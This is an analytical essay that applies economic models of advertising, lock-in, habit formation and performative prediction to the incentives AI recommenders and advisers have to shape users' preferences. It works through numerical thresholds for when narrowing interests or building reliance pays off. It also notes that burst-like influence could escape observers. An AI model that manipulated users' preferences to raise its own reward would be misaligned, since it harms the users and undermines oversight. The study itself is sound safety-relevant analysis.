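The threshold returns if the first unit of goodwill adds only a limited amount to earnings. Suppose some customers would buy without any advertising, so that earnings are 10√(G + 25). The first unit then adds 1 per period, and the firm advertises only if r + δ is below 1. If instead every unit adds, say, 0.6 per period up to a maximum stock of 100, the firm builds the full 100 when r + δ is below 0.6 and nothing when it is above.

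| Earnings per period | Best stock at r + δ = 0.5 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10√G | 100 | 39 | 25 | 6 |
| 10√(G + 25) | 75 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6G, up to G = 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The music case belongs in the bottom row because its gain is fixed. Oberman's adviser resembles the middle row because the first message adds a limited amount of reliance and later ones add less.

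The threshold can also disappear when small changes to the mix of songs lose very few plays. Suppose the recommender can replace any fraction x of the week's Band A songs with Band B, and the new taste grows in proportion to x. If Band A alone isn't quite the best mix for this week's plays, small changes around the best mix lose very little. Measure x from that mix, and suppose the loss is 10x² plays and the gain is x plays a week. At γ = 0.9 and with a permanent taste, the value is 9x − 10x². The full detour still loses 1 play, but a change of 0.45 gains about 2. Even at γ = 0.5, well below the break-even point of 0.909, a change of 0.05 gains slightly.

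So γ* applies to an act of a given size. If an agent can shape preferences slightly, doing so may be worthwhile at any γ above 0. But if every replaced song loses the same number of plays, the total loss is 10x and the original threshold applies at every size.

### Build quickly, then maintain

Because the firm can choose the best stock at each moment separately, it should reach that stock as fast as possible and then hold it. In the example with a best stock of 100, a firm with no goodwill spends 100 at once and 40 per period afterwards. If it starts with 150, it stops advertising for about one period, until forgetting has reduced the stock to 100. If spending is capped at 60 per period, a firm starting from none takes about 2.7 periods to reach 100, and with a cap of 30 it can never get above 75.

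An immediate jump is realistic only if a large burst of advertising works as well per unit of money as a small one. *Assessing the effect of advertising expenditures upon sales* (2018) describes Nerlove and Arrow's model as a sound starting point for most purposes, but lists extensions that drop this assumption, including non-linear responses and advertisements that become more effective (wear in) or less effective (wear out) over time. In the simulations of *Optimal double control problem for a PDE model of goodwill dynamics* (2014), optimal advertising peaked much later when the model included a non-linear response.

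Advertising sometimes builds more goodwill per unit of money when the spending comes in bursts. Suppose spending 20 in a period builds 5 units of goodwill, while spending 40 builds 40. Alternating between 0 and 40 then costs an average of 20 per period and builds an average of 20 units. *Optimal Advertising Expenditure* shows that whenever returns increase in this way, some rapid alternation between two levels is cheaper than steady spending. A recommender facing the same kind of response would shape preferences in bursts, and an observer who saw only a quiet period could wrongly conclude that it had no incentive to shape them.

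If advertising takes d periods to work, r and δ no longer enter only as a sum. The firm pays interest during the delay, but people can't forget an effect that hasn't appeared yet. The rule becomes

R′(G) = (r + δ)e^(rd).

With a delay of two periods, the firm with r = 0.1 and δ = 0.7 reduces its stock from 39 to 26, while the firm with r = δ = 0.4 reduces it from 39 to 8. Delay therefore deters an impatient agent much more than a patient one whose influence fades quickly. *On controlled linear diffusions with delay in a model of optimal advertising* studies a more general case, with random shocks, in which goodwill depends on the whole history of advertising and goodwill.

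The best time to advertise also depends on when goodwill earns money. Marinelli (2003), in *The stochastic goodwill problem*, considers a firm that wants goodwill on the day it launches a product and pays for advertising until then. Leave out the random shocks and suppose each unit of goodwill on launch day is worth m. Money spent s periods earlier has lost a fraction of its effect and also carries interest, so spending pays only if

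s < ln(m)/(r + δ).

At m = 2 and r + δ = 0.5, the firm should start about 1.4 periods before launch and spend as fast as it can. The music recommender changes listeners' preferences early because it collects extra plays every week. An agent scored on a single date, such as the day of a satisfaction survey, would change preferences just before that date.

### When the market fills up

Nerlove and Arrow put no limit on goodwill, but in the Vidale-Wolfe model the size of the market limits sales. Write S for the firm's share of the market. Each unit of spending adds a(1 − S) to the share, forgetting removes δS per period, and the whole market would earn the firm π per period. The same steps as before give the best share as the solution of

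aπ(1 − S)² = r(1 − S) + δ.

In this model, it pays a firm with no market share (S = 0) to advertise only if aπ > r + δ. Above that threshold, forgetting (δ) lowers the best share more than impatience (r) does. With aπ = 2, the best share is 53 per cent at r = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, but 66 per cent at r = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. A firm with a large share has few people left to win over, so replacing the customers it loses through forgetting becomes expensive, and impatience doesn't add to that expense.

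Suresh Sethi's 1983 model replaces 1 − S with its square root and adds random shocks. The cost usually rises with the square of advertising effort, so the first small effort costs almost nothing and there is no threshold. The firm also has no reason to raise its share in one jump. If the whole market is worth 1 per period, the response to a unit of effort is 1, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the firm starts by spending 0.38 per period. Without shocks, spending falls gradually to 0.15 as the firm's share approaches 61 per cent. Shocks don't change how much the firm should spend at a given share, but it spends more whenever its share drops.

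A recommender that could choose the strength of each nudge might follow a path like Sethi's, shaping the person's preferences most at the start and then slightly but indefinitely. A recommender limited to a few distinct actions would behave more like Oberman's adviser.

### Whether advertising changes tastes

Goodwill in these models is anything that raises future demand, which could be a taste for the product but could also be knowledge that it exists or the prestige of owning it. Bagwell notes that a standard one-period model of advertising assumes people respond to advertising without explaining why, which makes it unsuitable for judging whether the advertising is good for them. Nerlove and Arrow's model doesn't explain the response either, so it has the same limitation.

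Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, assume that advertising changes tastes. They measure its benefits by one fixed set of tastes, either from before the advertising or from after it, and find that a monopolist advertises too much by both standards. In Bagwell's account, their argument concerns advertising that raises the price. Existing customers pay more for what they were already buying, and the firm counts this as profit although society gains nothing from the transfer.

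A numerical version of one of Bagwell's examples shows how much the welfare result depends on the standard used. A hundred people value a product at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 10. With no production costs, the monopolist charges 5 and sells 50 units. Advertising at a cost of 40 raises everyone's valuation by a fifth, so the monopolist now charges 6 and sells to the same 50 people. Its profit rises by 10. But by either fixed standard, welfare falls by 40, because the same people have the same goods, the extra 50 they pay is only a transfer to the firm, and the advertising uses up 40.

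Critics object that this leaves out a benefit. If the 50 customers really enjoy the product more, their enjoyment has risen by 75 in total, and welfare has increased by 35. Bagwell describes an approach that includes this gain by using the original demand to measure welfare before the advertising and the new demand to measure it afterwards. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, adds that Dixit and Norman's result, when judged by post-advertising tastes, fails if there is more than one consumer, because the people who bought the product before may not be those who value it most afterwards. Advertising can then help by moving goods to people who have come to want them more. And if advertising doesn't raise the price, the transfer that their result depends on disappears.

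The alternative approach scores each situation the way real-time reward does. It credits the firm with 75 for making people value what they already had, and this kind of credit can make shaping preferences worthwhile for an AI agent. Dixit and Norman's fixed standards give no credit for a higher valuation alone. Someone who interprets goodwill as a changed preference therefore has to decide whether a higher valuation is a benefit before using the new preference to measure success.

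Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that advertising does not need to change tastes to make people buy more. They treat households as producers that combine goods, time and knowledge to make what they ultimately want, such as prestige. If advertising leads people to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a pair of shoes brings one and a half times as much prestige, then each unit of prestige from a 60-dollar pair costs two-thirds as much as before. People buy more because prestige has become cheaper, while their taste for it stays the same.

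They explain growing tastes in a similar way, with music as their main example. Listening builds "consumption capital", a skill that makes later listening more rewarding. On this account, the week of listening to Band B teaches the user to appreciate Band C, while her underlying tastes stay the same. Harmful addiction works the opposite way, since consuming something now makes the same enjoyment harder to get later.

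Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, assume that preferences stay fixed and treat advertisements as things people consume alongside the product. An advertisement can raise demand for a product and still be unpleasant. It is a good or a bad depending on whether people would pay to see it or would have to be paid, for example with a free television programme. Quiggin (2006), in *becker and murphy on advertising*, accepts this test but argues that most advertising is a bad by that standard, and points out that an advertisement can also raise demand by making people discontented with what they own. Bagwell adds that people can't always avoid advertisements they dislike, such as those on a passing bus, and that the theory's predictions often depend on assumptions about preferences that nobody can observe.

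The retention rate an analyst should expect depends on which account is right. If goodwill is a listening skill, it may outlast the campaign by years. If people enjoy a product more only while they are seeing its advertisements, the effect may end almost as soon as the advertising stops. During the campaign, both would look like a stronger preference.

Whether an economist calls θ a taste, or consumption capital within a taste that never changes, doesn't affect the agent's incentive. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, R(θ, a) is one fixed function of his state and the material he sees, so the best policy is the same under either name. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis that tastes are stable can't be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

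But the fixed-taste reading makes it easier to defend real-time reward, because the same tastes then measure Bob's −100 and his later +100, so the two can legitimately be added. This defence relies on the person foreseeing the consequences. Stigler and Becker argue that someone who takes heroin with an accurate view of the consequences is better off than if others had prevented it. Many reluctant piano pupils might accept the lessons if they knew how they would feel later. If Bob knew exactly what he would come to believe and still refused, the positive total would not describe what he wanted, even if his new beliefs were called "capital".

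## Use the theory of switching costs and habits

Someone who has learned one spreadsheet program has to learn another if she changes supplier. Economists call the money, effort or annoyance of changing a *switching cost*, written s. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how firms use introductory offers and low early prices to compete for the market power that switching costs will give them later. Such a firm gives up profit now for easier profit later, like an advertiser building goodwill. But here the customer may foresee the higher price, and her patience affects how she responds.

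A switching cost doesn't have to involve a change in preferences. A customer may like two programs equally and stay with one only to avoid the effort of switching. But some switching costs are psychological. Jack Brehm reported in 1956 that people rated a product more highly after choosing it.

### Lock-in over two periods

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs 10 to make, and a customer needs one unit in each of two periods. Switching firms in the second period would cost her 4. Even if the rival offered her a unit at 10, she would pay 14 in total, so her current supplier can charge just under 14 and make a profit of almost 4.

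If the firms' discount factor γ is 0.9, this profit is worth 3.6 in the first period. Each firm will accept a loss of up to 3.6 to win the customer, so competition drives the first price down to 6.4. In general, the first price is the production cost minus γs, and the second is the production cost plus s.

The early price cut of 3.6 is the influence cost, and the later mark-up of 4 is the gain. For a gain that comes only once, the break-even discount factor is the cost divided by the gain, which is 0.9 here. This equals the firms' discount factor because competition deepens the price cut until the investment just breaks even. At γ = 0.5 the firms would still cut the price, but only by 2. So patience determines the size of the price cut, and there is no level of patience below which firms stop investing.

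Compared with a price of 10 in both periods, the customer saves 3.6 in the first period and pays 4 more in the second. If her discount factor is 0.5, she counts the later extra payment as 2 and gains 1.6 overall. If her discount factor is above 0.9, she would prefer the price of 10 in both periods. Foreseeing the mark-up doesn't help her avoid it, because both firms would charge it.

### Lock-in over many periods

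If the customer keeps buying indefinitely, the mark-up falls from 4 to 0.4. A rival that won her over could also profit from her in every later period, so it can afford to compensate her for switching. Her current supplier has to charge a price at which this isn't worthwhile for the rival. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, analyse this case for identical products and find equilibria with a mark-up of up to

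(1 − γ)s.

With γ = 0.9 and s = 4, the current supplier charges 10.4 and the rival offers 6.4. The rival would lose 3.6 at first and then earn 0.4 in each later period, and those later earnings have a discounted value of 3.6. The introductory price is the same as in the two-period case, but the rival would recover its loss through a long series of small mark-ups.

If the customer has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the market each period, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The mark-up rises to 0.76 and the introductory price to 6.76. The customer now brings in profit for a shorter time on average, so a rival can't offer as much to win her.

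### One price for old and new customers

The firms above can charge new customers less than loyal ones. Many real firms have to charge everyone the same price, so a price cut that attracts new customers also reduces what the firm earns from loyal customers who would have stayed anyway. Economists use *harvesting* to mean charging loyal customers a high price, and *investing* to mean charging a low price to win future customers. The firm maximises this period's profit plus γ times the value of the customers it will have next period, so a less patient firm harvests more.

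In 1996, Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein found evidence of this in American supermarkets. During recessions, the chains with the least access to cash raised their prices relative to other chains. A firm that urgently needs money behaves as if its discount factor had fallen.

Economists used to expect harvesting to dominate, so that switching costs would raise average prices. *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs* (Rhodes, 2013) shows that this depends on the discount factors of the firms and their customers. In the model, two firms sell somewhat different products to customers who buy once when young and once when old, and whose tastes change at random in between. Without switching costs, both firms charge a price of 1. The model covers switching costs up to 0.7.

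In the long run each firm has half of the old customers, and its incentive to charge them more is exactly offset by its incentive to charge less and attract its rival's old customers. Only competition for young customers can then move the price. Firms cut prices to win young customers, who may stay with them when they are old. But young customers know that a firm that wins many of them today will charge more tomorrow, so a temporary price cut attracts patient ones less.

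φ is the customers' discount factor. Rhodes proves that switching costs lower the long-run price if γ is above a threshold between 0.5φs and 0.6φs. At s = 0.5, the threshold is only 0.25φ to 0.3φ. The table gives the long-run prices that follow from his equations at s = 0.5.

| | Impatient customers (φ = 0.1) | Patient customers (φ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient firms (γ = 0.1) | 0.99 | 1.02 |
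| Patient firms (γ = 0.9) | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Prices are lowest when firms are patient and customers are not. The firms then have the most to gain from locking customers in, and the customers respond most readily to a cheap first purchase. As Rhodes explains, the firms' incentive is usually stronger than the customers' because a customer who stays pays the firm the full price, while being locked in costs her only the difference between the two firms' prices.

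Prices can still rise if switching costs are very large. In a 1992 model by Beggs and Klemperer, nobody switches, so firms can't attract each other's old customers and prices are higher than without switching costs. In *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, Cabral argues that small switching costs have the opposite effect because the incentive to invest outweighs the incentive to harvest. Rhodes finds that harvesting can also dominate if people's tastes stay similar over time.

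Prices also depend on the relative size of the firms. In Rhodes's model, a firm that starts with more customers can charge up to 33 per cent more than its rival, so average prices may be high at first and fall as the firms become more equal in size. Fabra and Garcia, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, reach a similar result and conclude that switching costs should worry regulators only in concentrated markets.

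Rhodes proves that switching costs always make old customers worse off, even when prices fall, because these customers either pay to switch or stay with a product they like less. Young customers often gain so much from lower prices that they prefer a market with switching costs, even counting their later losses. For a small switching cost, this happens if φ is below 2γ/(3 − 2γ), or 0.5 when γ is 0.5. A young customer who cares little about her old age may therefore welcome an arrangement that she will later regret.

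### Evidence from orange juice and margarine

Dubé and colleagues tested the theory on supermarket purchases made in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. They used records from 354 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 444 that bought margarine. A household that always buys one brand may like it best, so repeat purchases alone don't reveal a switching cost. Better evidence comes from households that changed brands during a temporary price cut and kept buying the new brand after prices returned to normal. The researchers also let tastes vary widely between households in their statistical model, to avoid mistaking differences in taste for loyalty.

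The estimated switching costs were 15 to 60 per cent of the purchase price. When Dubé and colleagues put them into a model of competing firms, prices were lower than without switching costs. The 2009 published version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* reports prices up to 18 per cent lower in some simulations, and no increase even when switching costs were about as large as the price. Rhodes puts the reduction for the two products at 3 to 6 per cent.

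The purchases are real, but the price reductions come from simulations, since nobody observed the same market without brand loyalty. Brian Viard studied a real change in switching costs, which happened when American companies gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone provider. Rhodes reports that prices fell by 14 per cent, so switching costs had been raising prices in this market. He suggests that switching costs were much larger for toll-free numbers because a company that changed its number would have had to tell all its customers. Both results fit a pattern in the simpler simulations of Dubé and colleagues, where prices first fall and then rise as switching costs increase.

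In those simulations, Dubé and colleagues also set the firms' discount factor to zero. In their main version, where loyalty makes a product more attractive, average prices then rose with switching costs at every level. Myopic firms had no reason to invest in new loyalty, but they still exploited customers' existing loyalty. A myopic AI agent can also exploit preferences that it or another system shaped earlier.

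Low prices don't prove that a firm is investing, so an observer can't infer a seller's patience from its prices alone. In another version of the model, where switching brands reduces a customer's satisfaction, prices could fall even if firms were myopic, because more people stopped buying altogether. *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* also finds that firms have a short-term incentive to cut prices when switching costs are low.

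### Selling a habit

Switching costs tie a customer to one seller, while a habit makes her want the product itself more, so building a habit is closer to shaping preferences. In Becker and Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, past consumption builds up a stock that fades with time and makes further consumption more attractive. The theory assumes that consumers foresee this and take it into account. Oberman's AI adviser builds up a similar stock of reliance on advice.

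A simple example shows how the seller's patience and the customer's separately affect the outcome. A monopolist sells a product that costs 10 to make. A new customer values one unit at 8, so the firm can't profit from an ordinary sale. But using one unit gives her a habit, and quitting would mean one period of discomfort that she would pay 6 to avoid. After that period the habit is gone.

If a hooked customer keeps buying at a price P, she loses P − 8 in every period, which is worth (P − 8)/(1 − φ) in total. She prefers this to quitting, which costs her 6 once, if P is no higher than

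8 + 6(1 − φ).

At φ = 0 the firm can charge her 14, and at φ = 0.5 it can charge 11. If φ is above 2/3, she won't accept any price that covers the production cost. Patient customers would rather get the discomfort over with, so the firm can't profit from their habits.

The influence cost depends on whether the customer foresees the habit. If she doesn't, she pays up to 8 for the first unit, and the firm gives up 2. If she does, she subtracts the discounted cost of being hooked and pays only 8 − 6φ, so the firm gives up 2 + 6φ. In both cases it then gains 4 − 6φ per period for as long as she keeps buying, because each purchase renews the habit. The formula for a permanent change, γ* = c/(c + g), gives

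γ* = 1/(3(1 − φ)) if she doesn't foresee the habit, and

γ* = φ + 1/3 if she does.

| Customer's discount factor φ | Highest price once hooked | γ* if she doesn't foresee the habit | γ* if she foresees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 11.6 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 10.4 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 9.8 | never pays | never pays |

The investment becomes more attractive as the seller becomes more patient and the customer less patient. An impatient customer is easier to hook and less willing to quit. At φ = 0, she gives the consequences no weight, so foresight doesn't protect her.

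A seller can profit from hooking a customer only if the two differ in patience or she fails to foresee the habit. Otherwise, hooking her creates no value for the two to share, because each unit costs 2 more to make than it is worth to someone without the habit.

### An AI agent rewarded by approval

Oberman notes that the adviser in his model chooses between building reliance and answering plainly, which has the same structure as a firm's choice between investing and harvesting. The basic trade-off and the effect of the agent's patience therefore carry over. Other results change because there is only one agent and it earns approval instead of money.

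Competing firms spend the profit they expect from a locked-in customer on winning her. A single agent has no competitors, so in the music case with γ = 0.95, nothing forces it to use its net gain of 9 plays from the detour to improve the user's first week. The finding that switching costs can lower average prices doesn't apply to a single agent either, because it depends on firms competing for customers.

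A personalised agent can also treat new and established users differently, as a firm does when it offers different prices to new and loyal customers. It can then invest in building a new user's taste while harvesting the benefits of tastes it has already built in others, without trading one off against the other.

Without prices, the person can also have the worse experience first. A customer enjoys the introductory offer and dislikes the later mark-up, but a music listener enjoys the week of Band B less than usual and rates the later recommendations more highly. The answers from Oberman's adviser also improve once it stops building reliance. Someone looking for an unusually generous start followed by worse treatment would therefore miss this kind of influence.

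The company that runs the agent may still charge for it, even if the agent is rewarded only for approval. Once users rely on the service, the company could raise the subscription price or spend less on quality. The pricing models then apply to the company, but the agent's incentive still depends on its own reward.

The person's patience affects an approval-seeking agent's decision only if it changes the ratings or behaviour that the agent is rewarded for. Suppose the listener realises that the week of Band B will permanently change her taste, and dislikes the prospect as much as losing half a play a week. If she skips enough songs that week to match that dislike, the influence cost rises by 0.5φ/(1 − φ) plays. This increase is half a play at φ = 0.5, which raises γ* from 0.909 to 0.913, and 4.5 plays at φ = 0.9, which raises γ* from 0.909 to 0.935.

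If she looks forward to the new taste by the same amount and plays more songs that week, the cost at φ = 0.9 falls to 5.5 plays and γ* to 0.846. Her foresight can therefore discourage the agent from making changes she would regret and encourage it to make ones she would welcome. But this only works if she recognises the change in advance, and a recommendation for an unfamiliar band gives her little reason to suspect one.

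## Price the gain from a more predictable person

In the music case, the recommender gains because fans of Band C play more songs. It could also gain if a listener's choices became easier to guess, even if she liked music no more than before. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument about social media in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He considers an algorithm that earns reward when a user clicks on what it shows. Russell writes that "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than simply to learn what the user likes. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quotes the passage at length.

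Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that recommenders seem to make people more predictable through a long process of behaviour change (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). He based this on theory and simulations, and cited a 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which he co-wrote. That paper is about the broader category of preferences that are easier to satisfy, which includes the taste for Band C. Russell also raises this broader worry in *If We Succeed* (2022).

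### The hit rate

Suppose a recommender has room for one item, and the person clicks if its topic is the one she wants at that moment. The *hit rate* is the expected number of clicks per recommendation. If she wants topic i with probability pᵢ and the recommender shows it with probability qᵢ, the hit rate is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ.

The recommender's hit rate is a weighted average of her choice probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The recommender reaches that maximum by always showing her most likely choice, so its best hit rate rises as her choices concentrate on one topic.

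If she chooses equally among five topics, the best hit rate is 0.2. Suppose the recommender narrows her interests until she chooses one topic 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The hit rate is now 0.6, a gain of 0.4 clicks per step. If the change is permanent and costs 2 clicks,

γ* = 2/(0.4 + 2) ≈ 0.83.

Maystre and colleagues describe two recommenders. Narrowing her interests would benefit the one with a discount factor of 0.9 but not the one with 0.4. The payback horizon is 6 steps. If her old interests gradually return, narrowing can benefit a recommender only if more than 80 per cent of the change survives each step, because 0.4/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share that survives, has to exceed 2.

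A recommender with a hit rate of 0.2 would need ten steps of showing her things she never clicks on to lose 2 clicks, and the gains would start only after that. The recommender is then comparing 0.2 clicks a step from now on with 0.6 clicks a step after a ten-step wait. The second is better if 0.6γ¹⁰ is above 0.2, so the break-even γ is 0.896. Treating the loss as if it all came in one step makes a slow campaign look more attractive than it is.

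The gain also depends on how many items fit on the screen. If two fit, the recommender shows the two topics she is most likely to want and gets a click if she wants either.

| Items shown at once | Hit rate before narrowing | Hit rate after | Gain per step | γ* at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.870 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.909 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.952 |
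| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | never pays |

By this reasoning, an app that plays one video at a time has more to gain from a predictable user than an app that shows a full page of choices.

The calculation doesn't favour extreme topics, since the recommender gains as much from someone who wants gardening videos 60 per cent of the time as from someone who wants conspiracy theories just as often. Russell expects recommenders to increase polarisation because he also assumes that people with more extreme views and tastes are more predictable. He presents this assumption as common sense in his testimony.

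### Learning a preference or changing it

A recommender may predict badly because it hasn't yet learned a person's preferences, or because those preferences vary. To predict better, it needs to change those preferences only in the second case.

Suppose a person always wants the same one of two topics, football or cookery, and the recommender doesn't know which. Its first guess has a hit rate of 0.5. It learns her topic from whether she clicks, so its hit rate is 1 from then on, and changing her preferences can't raise it further. Even a myopic agent gets this benefit, because both first guesses are equally good and it doesn't have to sacrifice any expected clicks to learn her topic.

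Another person wants football half the time and cookery half the time, at random. However long the recommender watches her, its hit rate stays at 0.5. If it shapes her preferences until she wants football 90 per cent of the time, it gains 0.4 clicks per step. If shaping them loses it 2 clicks, γ* is again 0.83.

Many people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose someone wants one of the topics 70 per cent of the time, and the recommender has yet to learn which one. Learning raises the hit rate from 0.5 to 0.7, and shaping could raise it to 0.9. Shaping therefore adds only 0.2 to what learning alone achieves, so γ* is 0.909. An analyst who credited shaping with the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9 would get a γ* of 0.83 and wrongly conclude that a recommender with γ = 0.85 had an incentive to shape the person's preferences.

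| What the person wants | Hit rate at first | After learning | After shaping | Gain from shaping | γ* at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same topic | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | never pays |
| One topic 70% of the time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.909 |
| Each topic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.833 |

How much a recommender can learn depends on what it can observe. If the person in the bottom row tends to want cookery before dinner and football at weekends, a recommender that knows the time might guess correctly 80 per cent of the time. Shaping would then gain only 0.1 per step, and γ* would rise to 0.952. More data about a person can therefore weaken the incentive to change her, although it might also make changing her easier.

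A recommender's hit rate rises both when it learns a person's preferences and when it shapes them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that it is hard to tell whether a system has learned about its users, whether they have changed on their own, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that earn it more reward. The Forum post adds that a recommender can introduce someone to a channel she had never heard of. Knowing about the channel makes her later clicks easier to predict, though her preferences may not have changed.

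### Performative prediction

Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* if making it affects the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer more interest, and so makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two goals for such a model. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error once its effect on people's behaviour is included.

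The paper's biased-coin example shows the difference. In a version about clicks, a model predicts that one type of user clicks with probability 0.5 + w, and the user actually clicks with probability 0.5 + μ + εw, where μ is the user's own leaning and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. For a second type of user, who leans the other way, the signs of μ and w are reversed. The best w for data collected before the model was in use is μ. The stable value is μ/(1 − ε), and the value with the lowest squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

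| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old data | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates, predicting 83 per cent when the true figure is 77. The exaggeration adds some error, but it also makes the user more predictable, which removes more error than the exaggeration adds.

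If users take one period to respond, moving from the stable model to the optimal one adds about 0.0069 to the error in the first period, because the prediction is exaggerated, and lowers it by about 0.0042 in every later period. The move therefore breaks even at γ* = 0.625. At any γ above 0, some smaller exaggeration is worthwhile, as with the small changes to the week's mix of songs in the music case.

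But accuracy and clicks are different goals. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable, so a system would earn a high reward for accuracy from her but none for clicks. Companies that sell predictions have a reason to care about accuracy. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes how a platform could predict what a user will do, push her towards that behaviour, and then show the customer how accurate the prediction was.

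The extra gain from steering can be small or large. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the error function is well behaved and people's behaviour doesn't respond too sharply to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case with squared error in which the stable model can be worse than the optimal one by any amount. A system that predicts accurately may still be influencing people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

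### How far a platform can steer people

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) separates learning from steering in the same way. It defines a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that any of the firm's available actions would cause. It proves that steering can reduce the firm's prediction error by at most four times its performative power, multiplied by a constant that measures how sharply the error responds to changes in the data.

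The hit rate has a simpler limit. Probabilities add up to 1, so the most likely choice can gain only what the other choices lose. In the five-topic case, the favourite gains 0.4 and the other four lose 0.1 each, so the total change is 0.8 and the hit rate rises by half of that. If the platform could cause a total change of only 0.2, the hit rate would rise by at most 0.1, and at a cost of 2 clicks γ* would be at least 0.952. Someone who knows the limits of a platform's influence can therefore rule out the investment for less patient agents without knowing which change those agents would choose. But the limit has to cover everything the agent could do over time, since many small changes may move people further than one large one.

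Hardt and colleagues also estimate performative power from a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised clicks by 0.0048 per showing, or 21 per cent of the second position's click rate. This is a minimum estimate of the search firm's performative power, because the firm may have stronger actions available. The extra clicks don't show that preferences changed, since people may just click on what they see first.

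A company can steer its users even if no designer or algorithm plans ahead. Hardt and colleagues point out that choosing a model by randomised experiment already takes its effect on people into account. If a company compares two recommenders for a month and keeps the one that gets more clicks, it may choose the one that made its users more predictable. The length of the test acts as the horizon. In the five-topic case, the company would reject the recommender that narrows people's interests if the test ran for fewer than 6 steps, and keep it if the test ran longer.

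### Evidence on narrowing

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Researchers have, however, measured how recommendations affect the variety of what people consume. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a Spotify experiment in which some users got podcast recommendations based on their music listening and others got podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personal recommendations raised podcast streams by about 29 per cent. They lowered the diversity of each person's podcasts by about 11.5 per cent on average, but raised the diversity across all users by about 6 per cent.

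So each person's listening became narrower, while people differed more from one another. This fits the hit-rate argument, which requires each person to concentrate on something, though not necessarily the same thing as everyone else. It fits equally well with a recommender that learns people's tastes without changing them, because someone who gets recommendations close to her existing tastes will also play a narrower range of podcasts.

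*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) reports that recommendations worked better for users with less varied tastes, as one would expect if predictable people are easier to serve. But users who listened to more varied music were more likely to stay with the service and to start paying for it. This is only a correlation, since keen listeners may both explore more and stay longer. If variety does keep people subscribed, broadening tastes would help a recommender that is optimized for subscriptions.

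Experiments on political opinions have found little support for Russell's expectation of growing polarisation. He told the Senate that secrecy at social media companies made large-scale tests impossible. The same week, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) published *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, a study done with Meta. They gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't become detectably less polarised. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube, where politically slanted recommendations had limited effects on opinions. Neither study measured whether people became more predictable. A three-month study could also miss the long-term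 process Russell describes, and a short experiment almost certainly would.

### Boredom and noise

A person whose feed has become monotonous may stop using the app. In the five-topic case with γ = 0.95, narrowing has a net value of 5.6 clicks if she is certain to stay. The whole gain disappears if narrowing gives her a slightly more than 5 per cent chance of leaving after each later step. That would be a very high rate of leaving per recommendation for a product people use many times a day. For an agent closer to break-even, a lower rate would erase the gain.

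Competition can make it easier to leave a platform. Hardt and colleagues model people who adapt to a platform's decisions, such as video makers who change their videos to rank higher. They find that a platform's power is limited by how much better it is than the alternatives, and that under certain conditions this power falls to zero when two platforms are equally good. Viewers' tastes may not follow this model, but a viewer with a good alternative also has less reason to put up with a dull feed.

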